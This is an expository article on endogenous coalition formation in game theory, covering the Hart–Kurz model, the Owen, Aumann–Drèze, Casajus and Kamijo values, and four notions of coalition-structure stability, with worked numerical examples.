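# Endogenous coalition formation: the Hart–Kurz model and its successors

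## Coalitions, payoffs and the question of who joins whom

Endogenous coalition formation is the part of game theory that studies which groups people form when they can choose their partners and make binding agreements. For example, firms decide whether to join a cartel, countries whether to enter a customs union, and parties whether to share a government. A group's gains often depend on what everyone else does, so a firm considering a cartel has to think about whether its rivals will form their own. The formation is called endogenous because the theory explains which groups form, whereas most of cooperative game theory starts from existing groups and works out how they might divide their gains.

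In *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983), Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz set out to explain how players form groups. They first determined what each player could expect in every possible division of the players into groups, then looked for divisions that would last. Abe's *Stable Coalition Structures* (2019) describes the goal as predicting which division will emerge and then hold because no set of players can do better by leaving it.

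### Groups and what they earn

A player is anyone who makes decisions in the game, whether a person, a firm or a country. A coalition is a group of players who decide jointly, and a player who stands alone counts as a coalition of one. Players 1, 2 and 3 can form seven coalitions: three single players, three pairs, and the grand coalition of everybody. A coalition structure is a division of all the players into separate coalitions. Three players have five possible structures, written 123, 12|3, 13|2, 23|1 and 1|2|3, where 12|3 means that 1 and 2 are together and 3 is alone. The number of structures rises to 15 for four players and 115,975 for ten.

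A characteristic function is the simplest way to describe what groups can earn. It assigns each coalition one number, its worth, regardless of what the other players do. In the three-player majority game, for example, the players divide one unit of money by majority vote, so any two of them can decide the division. A single player is worth 0, a pair is worth 1, and the grand coalition of all three is also worth 1.

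John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, measured a coalition's worth by what it could secure if outsiders did all they could to hurt it. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, a survey written for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, find this assumption harmless when one side's gain is the other's loss but hard to defend otherwise. A cartel, for example, has little reason to fear that its rivals will flood the market and wipe out all profits, including their own.

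*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) offered a more general description, the partition function, which gives each coalition a worth that depends on how the other players have grouped themselves. The difference matters in Ray and Vohra's public-goods example, which is used below to compare models. Three people can each pay towards something that benefits all three, such as cleaner air. Members of a coalition choose their contributions together, taking into account the benefit to one another but not to outsiders. An outsider enjoys whatever the others provide. The payoffs are as follows.

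| Coalition structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 23\|1 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| 13\|2 | 7 | 16 | 7 | 30 |
| 12\|3 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| 1\|2\|3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Player 1 is alone in both 23|1 and 1|2|3 but earns 16 in the first and 6 in the second. A characteristic function gives each coalition a single value, so it cannot represent this situation. The difference of 10 is an externality between coalitions, which is the effect on one coalition when other players join together or split up. This externality is positive because player 1 gains when 2 and 3 form a coalition. Externalities can also be negative, for example when two firms pool a patent that cuts their costs and the third firm usually suffers.

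A partition function specifies the worth of each coalition, but not how its members divide it. In 23|1, players 2 and 3 have 14 between them, which they could split 10 and 4. A valuation specifies what each player gets in each coalition structure. The table above is a valuation because it lists each player's payoff, such as 7 each for players 2 and 3 in 23|1.

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, gives two grounds for working with valuations. In some models, groups form first and then share their gains by a known rule, so players can compare in advance what they would get in different groups. Hart and Kurz's model is of this kind, and its rule is the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value described below. In other cases the economic setting determines the payoffs, as when market competition determines what each firm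 in each cartel will earn. Bloch concedes that a fixed rule is a strong restriction. It prevents players from offering a reluctant partner a larger share in return for cooperation, which may be necessary in the public-goods example.

### Why the best outcome may not happen

The three players earn a total of 36 when all are in one coalition, 30 when one stays out, and 18 when each is alone. If they can transfer payoffs among themselves, the grand coalition can make everyone better off than any other arrangement does. Under 23|1, for instance, player 1 gets 16 and players 2 and 3 get 7 each. The grand coalition could pay player 1 slightly more than 16 and still leave players 2 and 3 with just under 10 each.

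Without transfers, any change from 23|1 would hurt player 1, who gets 16 there and less in every other structure. Ray and Vohra therefore treat 23|1 as efficient in the weak sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but inefficient in the stronger sense that the total payoff falls short of 36.

Each player has a strong incentive to stand alone. If one leaves the grand coalition while the other two stay together, her payoff rises from 12 to 16 and theirs fall from 12 to 7 each. Splitting up would lower their payoffs further, to 6 each. Every player would therefore like the other two to cooperate without her, but if all three hold out for that position, each gets 6.

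Two players would not face this difficulty. If both prefer acting together to acting apart, each loses by refusing, because no coalition remains for her to benefit from. Ray and Vohra observe that full cooperation must then result, even with externalities. The question of who joins whom becomes significant only when there are at least three players.

### The core and the Shapley value

The core is the oldest test of whether an agreement can survive the departure of a group. A division of the grand coalition's worth lies in the core if no coalition could give every one of its members more by acting on its own. In the majority game, call the shares x₁, x₂ and x₃. They add up to 1. For no pair to have reason to leave, each pair must already receive at least 1:

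x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities counts every share twice, so the shares must total at least 1.5. There is only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree on half each. Player 3, who has nothing, can offer player 1 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Player 2 can then offer player 3 half, which beats 0.4, and so on without end. The cycle would stop if all three together could win 1.5, because each could then get half and no pair could gain by leaving.

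Externalities make the core ambiguous, because what a departing player can get depends on what the others do next. In the public-goods example, suppose that a player who leaves expects the other two to split up. She then expects 6, a pair that leaves expects 14 together, and the division 12, 12, 12 is in the core. If she expects the other two to stay together, each player needs at least 16 to remain. That comes to 48 when only 36 is available, so the core is empty. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the forecast. Much of the later literature is an argument about which forecast players should make.

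The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, serves a different purpose. It gives each player one number that measures what the player contributes. Imagine the players arriving one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which her arrival raises the worth of the group already present. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all orders of arrival. For n players and a characteristic function v, player i receives

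φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Three players can arrive in six orders. In the majority game, the first to arrive adds nothing, the second completes a winning pair and adds 1, and the third adds nothing because the vote is already won. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each receives 1/3. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, lists the four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value: the whole worth is distributed, interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never contributes receives nothing, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of their values in each.

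A share of 1/3 each is a reasonable measure of the players' strength but a poor prediction of what they will do, because two of them can exclude the third, split the money evenly and get 1/2 each. The original Shapley value is based on the assumption that all the players end up together, which a theory of who joins whom cannot take for granted.

The core and the Shapley value can also differ sharply when the core is nonempty. Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns the only left-hand glove, and a pair is worth 1. The core gives everything to player 3, because the owners of the right-hand gloves can undercut each other. The Shapley value gives player 3 only 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, since player 1 adds 1 in one of the six possible orders, when she arrives after 3 and before 2, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed.

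### Three kinds of equilibrium

When a model specifies what each player can do, and not only what each group is worth, researchers look for an equilibrium. A strategy is a full plan of action for one player. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

Nash equilibrium can be too weak a test for group formation. Suppose the three players in the public-goods example vote on full cooperation, and everyone stands alone unless all three vote yes. If all three vote no, each gets 6, and no one can gain by switching because a single yes changes nothing. All three voting no is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though they would all be better off if they all voted yes.

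A strong equilibrium rules this out. It is a choice of strategies from which no group of players can jointly deviate so that every member gains. For single players this is the condition for Nash equilibrium, and strong equilibrium extends it to larger groups. In the vote, everyone voting yes is a strong equilibrium, but everyone voting no is not. The term goes back to Robert Aumann. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) summarises his earlier paper, which used the term for infinitely repeated games. The requirement is demanding, and some games have no strong equilibrium.

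Subgame perfect equilibrium applies to games in which players move in turn. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, even those it never does. This rules out threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose players 2 and 3 announce that they will split up if player 1 leaves for good. If player 1 believed them, she would stay, since she would get 12 by staying and 6 by leaving. But once she had left, splitting up would cut each of their payoffs from 7 to 6, so they would not carry out the threat.

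A small change in the numbers reverses the conclusion. In Ray and Vohra's example of three firms in one market, when one firm deserts, the other two earn 8 each if they stay together and 9 each if they separate, so the deserter should expect them to separate.

### Agreements that hold, and two ways to reach them

All the models from Hart and Kurz onwards assume that players keep an agreement for as long as it binds them. Ray and Vohra use a cartel to distinguish enforcement from formation. Enforcement concerns whether a member will secretly undercut the agreed price and how the others could punish it. Even if enforcement were perfect, the problem of formation would remain, because each firm would still have to decide whether to sign, and its decision would depend on whether it expected the remaining firms to set up a smaller cartel without it.

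Players may fail to reach an efficient outcome even when contracts can be enforced. Economists associate Ronald Coase with the idea that people who know all the facts and can sign any contract will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, which in the public-goods example is a total of 36. But a contract among all three players needs three signatures, and each player would rather stay out and let the other two sign one. Whether they reach 36 anyway depends on the negotiating rules, particularly on whether they can reopen a deal.

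Researchers have modelled those negotiations in two ways. In the older one, which Ray and Vohra call the blocking approach, groups are the actors, and the test of a proposed outcome is whether some coalition would do better by leaving, as with the core. This method needs few details about procedure, but its classical form doesn't specify what happens after a coalition leaves. When there are externalities, the departing coalition needs to know this to calculate its own gain.

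The bargaining approach makes individuals the actors. One player proposes a coalition and perhaps a division of its worth, the invited players accept or refuse, and a protocol determines who moves next. The game then determines how outsiders react. But the modeller has to choose the protocol, and that choice can matter a good deal. In the majority game under the protocols Ray and Vohra consider, two patient players form a pair and exclude the third. They share the money about equally if whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, and about two to one in favour of the proposer if the next proposer is chosen at random.

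Hart and Kurz's model stands between these traditions. Players act individually, each naming the coalition she wants at the same time as the others, but the solution concept is strong equilibrium, which requires that no group can change its choices together in a way that benefits all its members. To choose sensibly, a player has to know her payoff in every coalition structure. For games that start from a characteristic function, this requires a rule for assigning those payoffs, and by 1983 there was more than one.

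## What a place in a group is worth: from Aumann and Drèze to Hart and Kurz, 1974–1983

Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, show why players need to know their payoffs before they choose partners. In their example, a player alone earns 0, a pair earns 8 and all three together earn 9. The grand coalition produces the most, but because the players are interchangeable, each can expect 3 in it and 4 in a pair. Two players who happen to meet for lunch will therefore sign a deal at once and leave the third with nothing. The argument, which Aumann and Drèze credit to Michael Maschler, works only because the two can forecast both payoffs.

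Hart and Kurz could take such forecasts from either of two established rules. Both extend the Shapley value and coincide with it when all players form one coalition, but they are based on different ideas of what a group is for.

### Each group divides its own worth

Under Aumann and Drèze's rule, each group divides exactly what it can earn by itself. Aumann and Drèze proved that only one rule satisfies this condition together with versions of Shapley's other properties. That rule gives each player their Shapley value in the game played by their group alone. In the example above, players 1, 2 and 3 receive 4, 4 and 0 under 12|3.

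A player's payoff under this rule depends only on who is in her own group. That makes the rule easy to use, but it ignores her options outside the group, which real negotiators would mention. In the earlier game, players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove and player 3 owns the only left-hand one. In 13|2 the Aumann–Drèze value gives players 1 and 3 half each, although player 3 could pair with player 2 instead and player 1 has no other partner with a left-hand glove.

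Aumann and Drèze took the coalition structure as given, but they worried about why any structure except the grand coalition would arise. They rejected most of the usual explanations. For example, if antitrust law forbids a merger, the firms cannot credibly threaten to merge either, so the law should lower the worth of that coalition and not merely rule it out of the final structure. They found a better explanation in the fact that players keep some considerations out of the bargaining. Israeli professors could earn more abroad but prefer to live at home. If salaries reflected the strength of that preference, the most attached would earn the least, so colleagues might well agree to ignore it. A model can then treat the country as a fixed group and bargaining as only about money. Aumann and Drèze called this a partial analysis because it determines the players' payoffs if a structure forms,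 but not whether it will form.

### Groups that bargain as one

Guillermo Owen proposed the other rule in 1977. Under his rule, the groups share the worth of the grand coalition, and a group matters because its members negotiate together. *Coalition formation and stability* (Magaña and Carreras, 2018) contrasts Aumann and Drèze's isolated unions with Owen's bargaining unions. Aumann and Drèze's players stop bargaining once they have formed their groups, while Owen's players form groups first and then bargain over everything.

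The Owen value modifies the story of players arriving one at a time. As before, each player gets credit for what her arrival adds, but the average covers only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together, with no outsider between them. Player i receives

Owᵢ = Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ].

Here m is the number of groups and b is the number of players in i's group. The sum runs over every collection R of other groups and every set S of i's fellow members, and Q contains all the players in the groups of R. The first fraction is the share of group orders in which exactly the groups in R come before i's group. The second is the share of orders within i's group in which exactly the members of S come before her. The last bracket is what i adds when she arrives.

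The formula amounts to two rounds of bargaining. In the first, each group receives the Shapley value it would have if every group were a single player. In the second, the members divide that amount according to what each could contribute, both within the group and alongside other groups.

Owen derived the value from five axioms, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, set out. Three carry over from the Shapley value: efficiency (the players receive the whole worth of the grand coalition), additivity across games, and nothing for a player who never contributes. The other two adapt Shapley's equal treatment of interchangeable players:

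- **Symmetry within groups:** two interchangeable members of the same group receive the same.
- **Symmetry between groups:** two groups that are interchangeable as blocs receive the same total.

Owen's value differs from Aumann and Drèze's mainly in its efficiency condition. Aumann and Drèze require the payoffs in each group to add up to what that group can earn alone. Owen requires only that all the players' payoffs add up to what they can earn together, so a group can receive more or less than it could earn alone.

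Hart and Kurz derived the same formula from their own axioms and called it the coalition structure value. One of these axioms is additivity, which Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, considers mathematically convenient but not motivated by fairness. Anna Khmelnitskaya and Elena Yanovskaya later derived the formula without additivity, using efficiency, the two symmetry axioms and a requirement that a player's payoff depend only on her own contributions.

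Hart and Kurz preferred this value for a theory of who joins whom because they saw a coalition as a way for its members to get a better position when everybody bargains over the total. Workers who join a trade union, for example, stay at their factory rather than set up a rival one, and hope that a joint negotiator will get them more of the proceeds.

### Four voters, two of whom unite

Suppose four players divide one unit of money by vote, and any three can decide the division. A coalition of three or four is worth 1, and a smaller one is worth 0. Players 1 and 2 agree to act together, so the coalition structure is 12|3|4. The three groups can arrive in six orders, and the player who brings the third vote gets all the credit.

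| Order of arrival | Who brings the third vote |
|---|---|
| 12, then 3, then 4 | player 3 |
| 12, then 4, then 3 | player 4 |
| 3, then 12, then 4 | the later of players 1 and 2 |
| 4, then 12, then 3 | the later of players 1 and 2 |
| 3, then 4, then 12 | the earlier of players 1 and 2 |
| 4, then 3, then 12 | the earlier of players 1 and 2 |

The pair gets the credit in four of the six orders, or 2/3. Its members are interchangeable, so each receives 1/3. Players 3 and 4 get the credit in one order each and receive 1/6. The formula also gives 1/3 for player 1. She completes a majority when player 2 and exactly one outsider are already there, which contributes 1/12 for each of the two possible outsiders, and when both outsiders are there without player 2, which contributes 1/6.

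The Aumann–Drèze value for 12|3|4 is zero for all four players, since no group has three votes. This would be right if the groups were separate firms, because none of them could produce anything, but it would be strange in a parliament, where a bloc of two still sits in the same chamber as the other members and some majority will presumably pass a budget.

Repeating this calculation for each type of structure gives the numbers a player would compare before choosing partners. Four entries in a row are for players 1 to 4, in order.

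| Coalition structure | Owen value | Aumann–Drèze value |
|---|---|---|
| 1\|2\|3\|4 | 1/4 each | 0 each |
| 12\|3\|4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0 each |
| 12\|34 | 1/4 each | 0 each |
| 123\|4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 1234 | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

Under the Owen value, players 1 and 2 each gain 1/12 by uniting while the others stay apart, but they lose this gain if players 3 and 4 unite in response. This externality comes from bargaining over a common total, since a game defined by a characteristic function has no externalities of its own. Under the Aumann–Drèze value, a union of players 3 and 4 does not affect players 1 and 2.

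Bargaining as a bloc does not always help. Suppose that three players can share one unit only if all three agree. Separately, each gets 1/3. If players 1 and 2 form a bloc, only two parties must agree, and the Owen value gives each party 1/2. Players 1 and 2 then get 1/4 each, because they have merged two vetoes into one. John Harsanyi pointed out this paradox in 1977. It counts against any general claim that groups form for bargaining strength, but not against using the value in a theory of coalition formation, since players who can calculate the loss will stay apart.

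### Will the whole worth be there to divide?

The payoffs in 12|3|4 add up to 1, although no group in that structure can win a vote. The value distributes what the players would earn if they had not split into groups, and critics find this assumption the hardest to accept. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011), which compares the two values for networks where users help companies distribute files, calls the premise "delicate" because the players have to form the grand coalition and bargain against each other at the same time.

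The defence follows from Hart and Kurz's idea of a coalition. Many games are superadditive, meaning that two separate groups never earn less by joining forces. The grand coalition's worth is then the largest total available. If the groups settled for less, they could all gain by sharing the difference, and belonging to a group doesn't prevent a member from collecting a share. This is Coase's argument about efficient bargaining, applied to groups instead of individuals.

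In the example with worths of 0, 8 and 9, the defence looks weaker. For 12|3 the Owen value gives 4.25 each to players 1 and 2 and 0.5 to player 3, so all 9 units are distributed. Aumann and Drèze had considered this offer of a half and thought that the pair would not risk making it, because once player 3 joins the negotiation it is "wide open", and player 1 or player 2 could end up outside.

The disagreement is about commitment. If players 1 and 2 can commit to negotiating as a unit, they can safely invite player 3 and collect the extra 0.5. If they cannot, they do better to take their 8 and leave. The Owen value assumes this commitment, because it counts only orders of arrival that keep the group together. That seems reasonable for a party with strict voting discipline, but much less so for two people with only an informal agreement.

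The defence also requires the grand coalition to be the most productive arrangement, which it may not be. Aumann and Drèze mention two farmers who merge their farms and share the proceeds. Each may then work less carefully, so they may produce less in total than they did separately.

Externalities raise a further difficulty. In the public-goods example the total shrinks when the players split up, so a rule that always distributed 36 would ignore that loss. The payoffs there are closer to Aumann and Drèze's approach, since each coalition keeps what it earns given how the others are grouped. Owen himself has worked on a setting with externalities without using his value. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes study cooperation between firms in an oligopoly, and they borrow two assumptions from Hart and Kurz about how outsiders respond to a coalition but do not use the Owen value to assess payoffs.

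### Outside options without the grand coalition

A third approach keeps Aumann and Drèze's condition that each group divides only its own worth, but lets the members' opportunities outside the group affect the split. Harald Wiese proposed such a value in 2007, and *Outside options, component efficiency, and stability* (Casajus 2009) proposed another. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese 2010) compares the three values in the three-player glove game when the owner of the scarce glove has paired up with one of the others. That owner gets 1/2 under the Aumann–Drèze value, 2/3 under the Wiese value and 3/4 under the Casajus value.

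Casajus built his value on a condition about splitting. If a coalition breaks up, players who stay together must all gain or lose the same amount. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, show how this leads to a formula. Start from the grand coalition, where the other axioms force the payoffs to equal the Shapley value. Any other structure is the result of splitting the grand coalition, so within each group everybody's payoff must differ from her Shapley value by one common amount. Since the group has to distribute exactly its own worth, that amount is

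[ worth of the group − sum of its members' Shapley values ] / number of members.

In the glove game the two partners have Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6, which add up to 5/6. The pair is worth 1, so each partner receives an extra 1/12, for payoffs of 3/4 and 1/4.

Under this approach, a player who contributes nothing can receive a negative payoff. Suppose that players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, that player 3 adds nothing to anyone, and that the structure is 1|23. The pair 23 is worth 0, so anything player 2 gets for her better opportunities has to come from player 3. The Casajus value gives 1/4 to player 2 and −1/4 to player 3. Casajus and Kohl acknowledge that this may seem odd, but argue that the structure would not form because player 3 could avoid the loss by standing alone.

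Abe (2026), in *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions*, clarified how much weight the Casajus value gives to outside options. He defined a new value, the α-value, that counts outside options in full, and proved that the Casajus value is a weighted average of the α-value and the Aumann–Drèze value. The weight on the α-value is one divided by the size of the group, so outside options count for half in a pair and a tenth in a group of ten.

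Some discount seems necessary. In a glove game with two left-hand and four right-hand gloves, the α-value gives the left-hand member of a matched pair 1.1 and the right-hand member −0.1, though the right-hand member could get 0 by leaving. The Casajus value gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The reason the discount should depend on the size of the group is less obvious. Abe derives that dependence from the formula but offers no independent argument for it.

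### Groups that look after their members

*A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure* (Kamijo 2007), a working paper published in a journal in 2009, keeps Owen's assumption that the players produce the whole worth but changes how a group divides its share. Real groups often reallocate generously among their members, as mutual aid societies do, but under the Owen value a member who contributes nothing always receives nothing.

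In Kamijo's first step, each group receives its Shapley value in the game between groups, as in Owen's. In the second step, the members divide the group's own worth by the Shapley value of the game among themselves, and share equally anything the group received beyond that worth. This changes two of Owen's axioms. A player who adds nothing is guaranteed a payoff of zero only if her group also adds no more than its own worth to any combination of groups. And two members who are interchangeable inside the group must receive equal payoffs, even if one is more useful to outsiders.

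The example with 1|23, where only players 1 and 2 are productive together, brings out the difference between all four values.

| Value | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Drèze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Casajus | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Kamijo | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Kamijo's value treats players 2 and 3 alike because they can earn nothing as a pair, so each gets half of what the pair wins from player 1. This is doubtful as a prediction of who joins whom, since player 2 has a strong reason to leave a partner who takes half her gains. The value makes more sense for families or mutual insurance schemes, which people do not join and leave for each deal.

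In the four-player vote, the Kamijo value for 12|3|4 equals Owen's, and the Casajus value, like Aumann and Drèze's, is zero for everyone. The differences among the four values in this example come from the assumption about what the players produce, and the rule for sharing within a group makes no difference.

Prakash Shenoy's 1979 model of coalition formation used the Aumann–Drèze value, as Bloch notes, and Hart and Kurz chose Owen's value in 1983. Magaña and Carreras returned to the Aumann–Drèze value for a version of Hart and Kurz's game, arguing that players may well stop bargaining once their groups exist.

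## Naming a coalition: Hart and Kurz's two games and four kinds of stability, 1983–1984

A valuation gives the payoffs in every coalition structure but does not explain how the players form one. Hart and Kurz used a one-move game in which all players simultaneously name a coalition, and each must include herself. In a three-player game, player 1 can name 1, 12, 13 or 123. With n players, each has 2ⁿ⁻¹ strategies, because she can include or omit each of the others. She does not ask for a share of the proceeds, since the valuation already fixes the payoffs.

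Players may name conflicting coalitions, so the game needs a rule that turns their choices into groups. Hart and Kurz studied two such rules and called the resulting games model γ (gamma) and model δ (delta).

### From names to groups

In model γ, a coalition forms only if all its members name it. A player whose chosen coalition fails to form ends up alone. In model δ, all the players who name the same coalition end up together, even if other members of that coalition named something else.

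Suppose players 1 and 2 both name 123, while player 3 names 23. Under model γ, the coalition 123 fails because player 3 did not name it, and 23 fails because player 2 did not name it. All three players are then alone, in 1|2|3. Under model δ, players 1 and 2 form a coalition because they named the same one, and the result is 12|3.

In model γ, a coalition forms only if every player in it names it. In model δ, the players who name the same coalition form one together, even if other players in it name a different one. Their choices must still match exactly. If player 1 names 123 and player 2 names 12, they end up in different coalitions, although each named a coalition that includes the other.

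When every player names the group she ends up in, the two models give the same structure. They differ in what happens after a player breaks away. If all three players name 123 and player 3 then switches to naming only herself, model γ gives 1|2|3 and model δ gives 12|3.

### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

If every player names only herself, a player who names a larger coalition instead changes nothing, because nobody else has named it. Everyone standing alone is therefore a Nash equilibrium in both models whatever the payoffs, even if all players would earn far more together.

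In the public-goods example, all five coalition structures are Nash equilibrium outcomes under model γ, so the concept gives no prediction. A player's payoff falls from 12 to 6 if she leaves full cooperation and from 7 to 6 if she leaves a pair, and a player who stands alone cannot join the others unless they name her too.

Hart and Kurz therefore required a strong equilibrium, which must also withstand joint changes of announcement. A coalition structure is γ-stable if the announcements in which each player names the group she belongs to in that structure are a strong equilibrium of model γ, and δ-stable if the same announcements are a strong equilibrium of model δ. Players who deviate together need not all join the same coalition; four players can leave together and form two pairs, for instance.

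### Four assumptions about the outsiders

Hart and Kurz also defined α-stability and β-stability, in which the deviators have no particular forecast of what the others will do. These correspond to two versions of the core that Aumann introduced in 1967. To apply them, one lists the payoffs that each group can guarantee its members, then looks for structures that no group can improve on. For γ- and δ-stability, one has to write out the whole naming game and search it for strong equilibria.

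Abe showed in 2019 that all four notions reduce to direct comparisons between coalition structures. This saves a good deal of work, because five players can combine their names in more than a million ways but form only 52 structures. Take a structure P and any group T that might leave its present partners and rearrange itself. Then P is

- α-stable if no group T has an arrangement that makes all its members better off however the outsiders arrange themselves;
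- β-stable if no group T can find, for each arrangement of the outsiders, some arrangement of its own that makes all its members better off;
- γ-stable if no group T has an arrangement that makes all its members better off when the partners they desert become single and all other groups stay as they are;
- δ-stable if no group T has an arrangement that makes all its members better off when the partners they desert stay together and all other groups stay as they are.

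Abe illustrates the last two conditions with eight players in the structure 123|456|78. Players 3 and 4 leave their groups to form a pair. Under γ, the partners they leave behind each end up alone, giving 1|2|34|5|6|78. Under δ, the remaining members of each group stay together, giving 12|34|56|78. Players 7 and 8 stay together in both cases because their group loses no one.

α-stability and β-stability differ in whether a deviating group must choose its arrangement before the outsiders choose theirs or can respond to them. Suppose players 1 and 2 would gain by pairing up if 3 and 4 pair up, and by standing apart if 3 and 4 stand apart, but would lose from any mismatch. Under α, 1 and 2 must choose first, so 3 and 4 can always produce a mismatch, and the possible deviation does not rule out α-stability. Under β, 1 and 2 can respond to whatever 3 and 4 do, so they always gain and the structure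 is not β-stable. With only three players the two notions coincide, because either the deviators or the outsiders number at most one and so have no choice to make.

Every γ-stable or δ-stable structure is β-stable, and every β-stable structure is α-stable, because gaining from a deviation is harder when the deviators must allow for more possible reactions. If no group can gain against the one arrangement of the outsiders that model γ or model δ prescribes, then no group can gain against every arrangement.

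Bloch places these notions on a scale from pessimism to optimism. α-stability is at the pessimistic end, because players move only if they are certain to gain. Core stability, from Shenoy's 1979 model, is at the optimistic end, because a group leaves if it would gain under the outsiders' most favourable reaction. A core-stable structure is stable in all four of Hart and Kurz's senses, but such structures are rare. The public-goods example has none, because in every structure some player would rather stand alone while the other two cooperate.

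The same assumptions about outsiders appear in games where players can divide a total freely. For example, *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) defines the γ-core as the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could earn if all outsiders acted alone.

### The public-goods example, deviation by deviation

The public-goods example has three kinds of structure to check: full cooperation, a pair with one player outside, and all alone.

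Under full cooperation, each player gets 12. Two players who leave get 7 each if they form a pair and 6 each if they separate. No other structure gives all three players more than 12 each. Only a player who leaves alone could gain. Under γ, the other two then split up, and she gets 6. Under δ, they stay together, and she gets 16. Full cooperation is therefore γ-stable but not δ-stable.

In 23|1, player 1 gets 16 and the others get 7 each. Player 1 already has the highest payoff in the example, so she will not join any deviation. Without her, players 2 and 3 can only separate, which would give them 6 each instead of 7. So the structure is stable under both γ and δ, and by symmetry so are 13|2 and 12|3.

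When all three players are alone, each gets 6. Any two of them can raise their payoffs to 7 by naming each other, and all three can reach 12 by naming the grand coalition. The pair's gain does not depend on a forecast of how outsiders will react, since the third player is the only outsider and has nobody to join or leave. The structure is therefore unstable under all four notions.

| Coalition structure | α | β | γ | δ |
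|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | stable | stable | stable | unstable |
| 12\|3, 13\|2, 23\|1 | stable | stable | stable | stable |
| 1\|2\|3 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |

If the remaining members stay together when a player leaves a coalition, only partial cooperation is stable, with a total of 30 instead of the 36 from full cooperation. If they break up, full cooperation is also stable, as are the three less productive structures. Neither model determines which player gets the favoured position outside the coalition.

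### When the four notions agree

Without externalities between coalitions, a deserter's payoff is the same whether her former partners scatter or stay together, so all four notions of stability coincide, as Abe notes.

If externalities are positive, deserters do better when their former partners stay together, so they have more reason to leave under δ. Every δ-stable structure is therefore γ-stable, as in the public-goods example. With negative externalities, every γ-stable structure is δ-stable. In either case α and β coincide, because one reaction by the outsiders is always the worst for the deviators. With positive externalities, that reaction is for every outsider to stand alone, and any arrangement that leaves the deviators better off against it also does so against every other reaction.

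Abe also gives conditions that guarantee a stable structure. The grand coalition is stable in all four senses if, whenever several groups merge, each of them contains at least one member who does not lose. No group could then leave the grand coalition and make all its members better off, because at least one of them would do no worse if everybody merged again. The public-goods example fails this condition, since player 1 loses 4 when she joins the others. The structure in which every player stands alone is stable in all four senses if externalities are negative and any group formed from single players would include someone who did at least as well alone.

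The difficult case is the one where merging hurts the members but helps everybody else. Abe constructed this four-player game, in which the players are interchangeable, so a player's payoff depends only on the sizes of the groups:

| Coalition structure | Each player who has partners | Each player who is alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1 | – |
| 123\|4 | 2 | 7 |
| 12\|34 | 5 | – |
| 12\|3\|4 | 3 | 6 |
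| 1\|2\|3\|4 | – | 4 |

No structure is γ-stable or δ-stable. When all four players are alone, they can form two pairs and each get 5 instead of 4. From 12|34, player 1 can leave player 2 and get 6 instead of 5. Players 3 and 4 then get 3 each, so player 3 leaves and gets 4, and all four are alone again. The grand coalition and the group of three are also unstable, because any member does better alone. But 12|34 is α-stable and β-stable, because a player who leaves her pair cannot be sure that the other pair will stay together, and if it breaks up she gets 4 instead of 5.

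Cartels belong to the same difficult class. In a Cournot oligopoly, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The members of a cartel choose their output together and share the profit equally. In the version Abe analyses, each member earns 1/[s(k + 1)²], where s is the size of its cartel and k is the number of cartels in the market, counting a lone firm as a cartel of one. When two cartels merge, k falls, so every firm outside the merger gains.

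Abe proved that a market with three or more firms has no δ-stable structure, while a monopoly of all the firms is always α-, β- and γ-stable. With five firms, each earns 1/20 in the monopoly. A firm that leaves earns 1/9 if the other four stay together and 1/36 if they split into single firms.

Other structures can also be γ-stable, in a pattern that looks erratic. A cartel of all firms but one is γ-stable only when the market has six or eight firms. With seven firms, the six cartel members earn 1/54 each and can split into two groups of three, in which they earn 1/48 each. With six firms, the five members earn 1/45 each and cannot split evenly. If they divide into a pair and a trio, the pair gains but the other three fall to 1/48. A cartel of seven in a market of eight is stable for the same reason. In a market of ten, however, the nine members earn 1/81 each and can all gain by splitting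 into groups of four and five, which earn 1/64 and 1/80 each. In larger markets other structures become γ-stable, such as two cartels of seven and five among twelve firms.

### Majority votes

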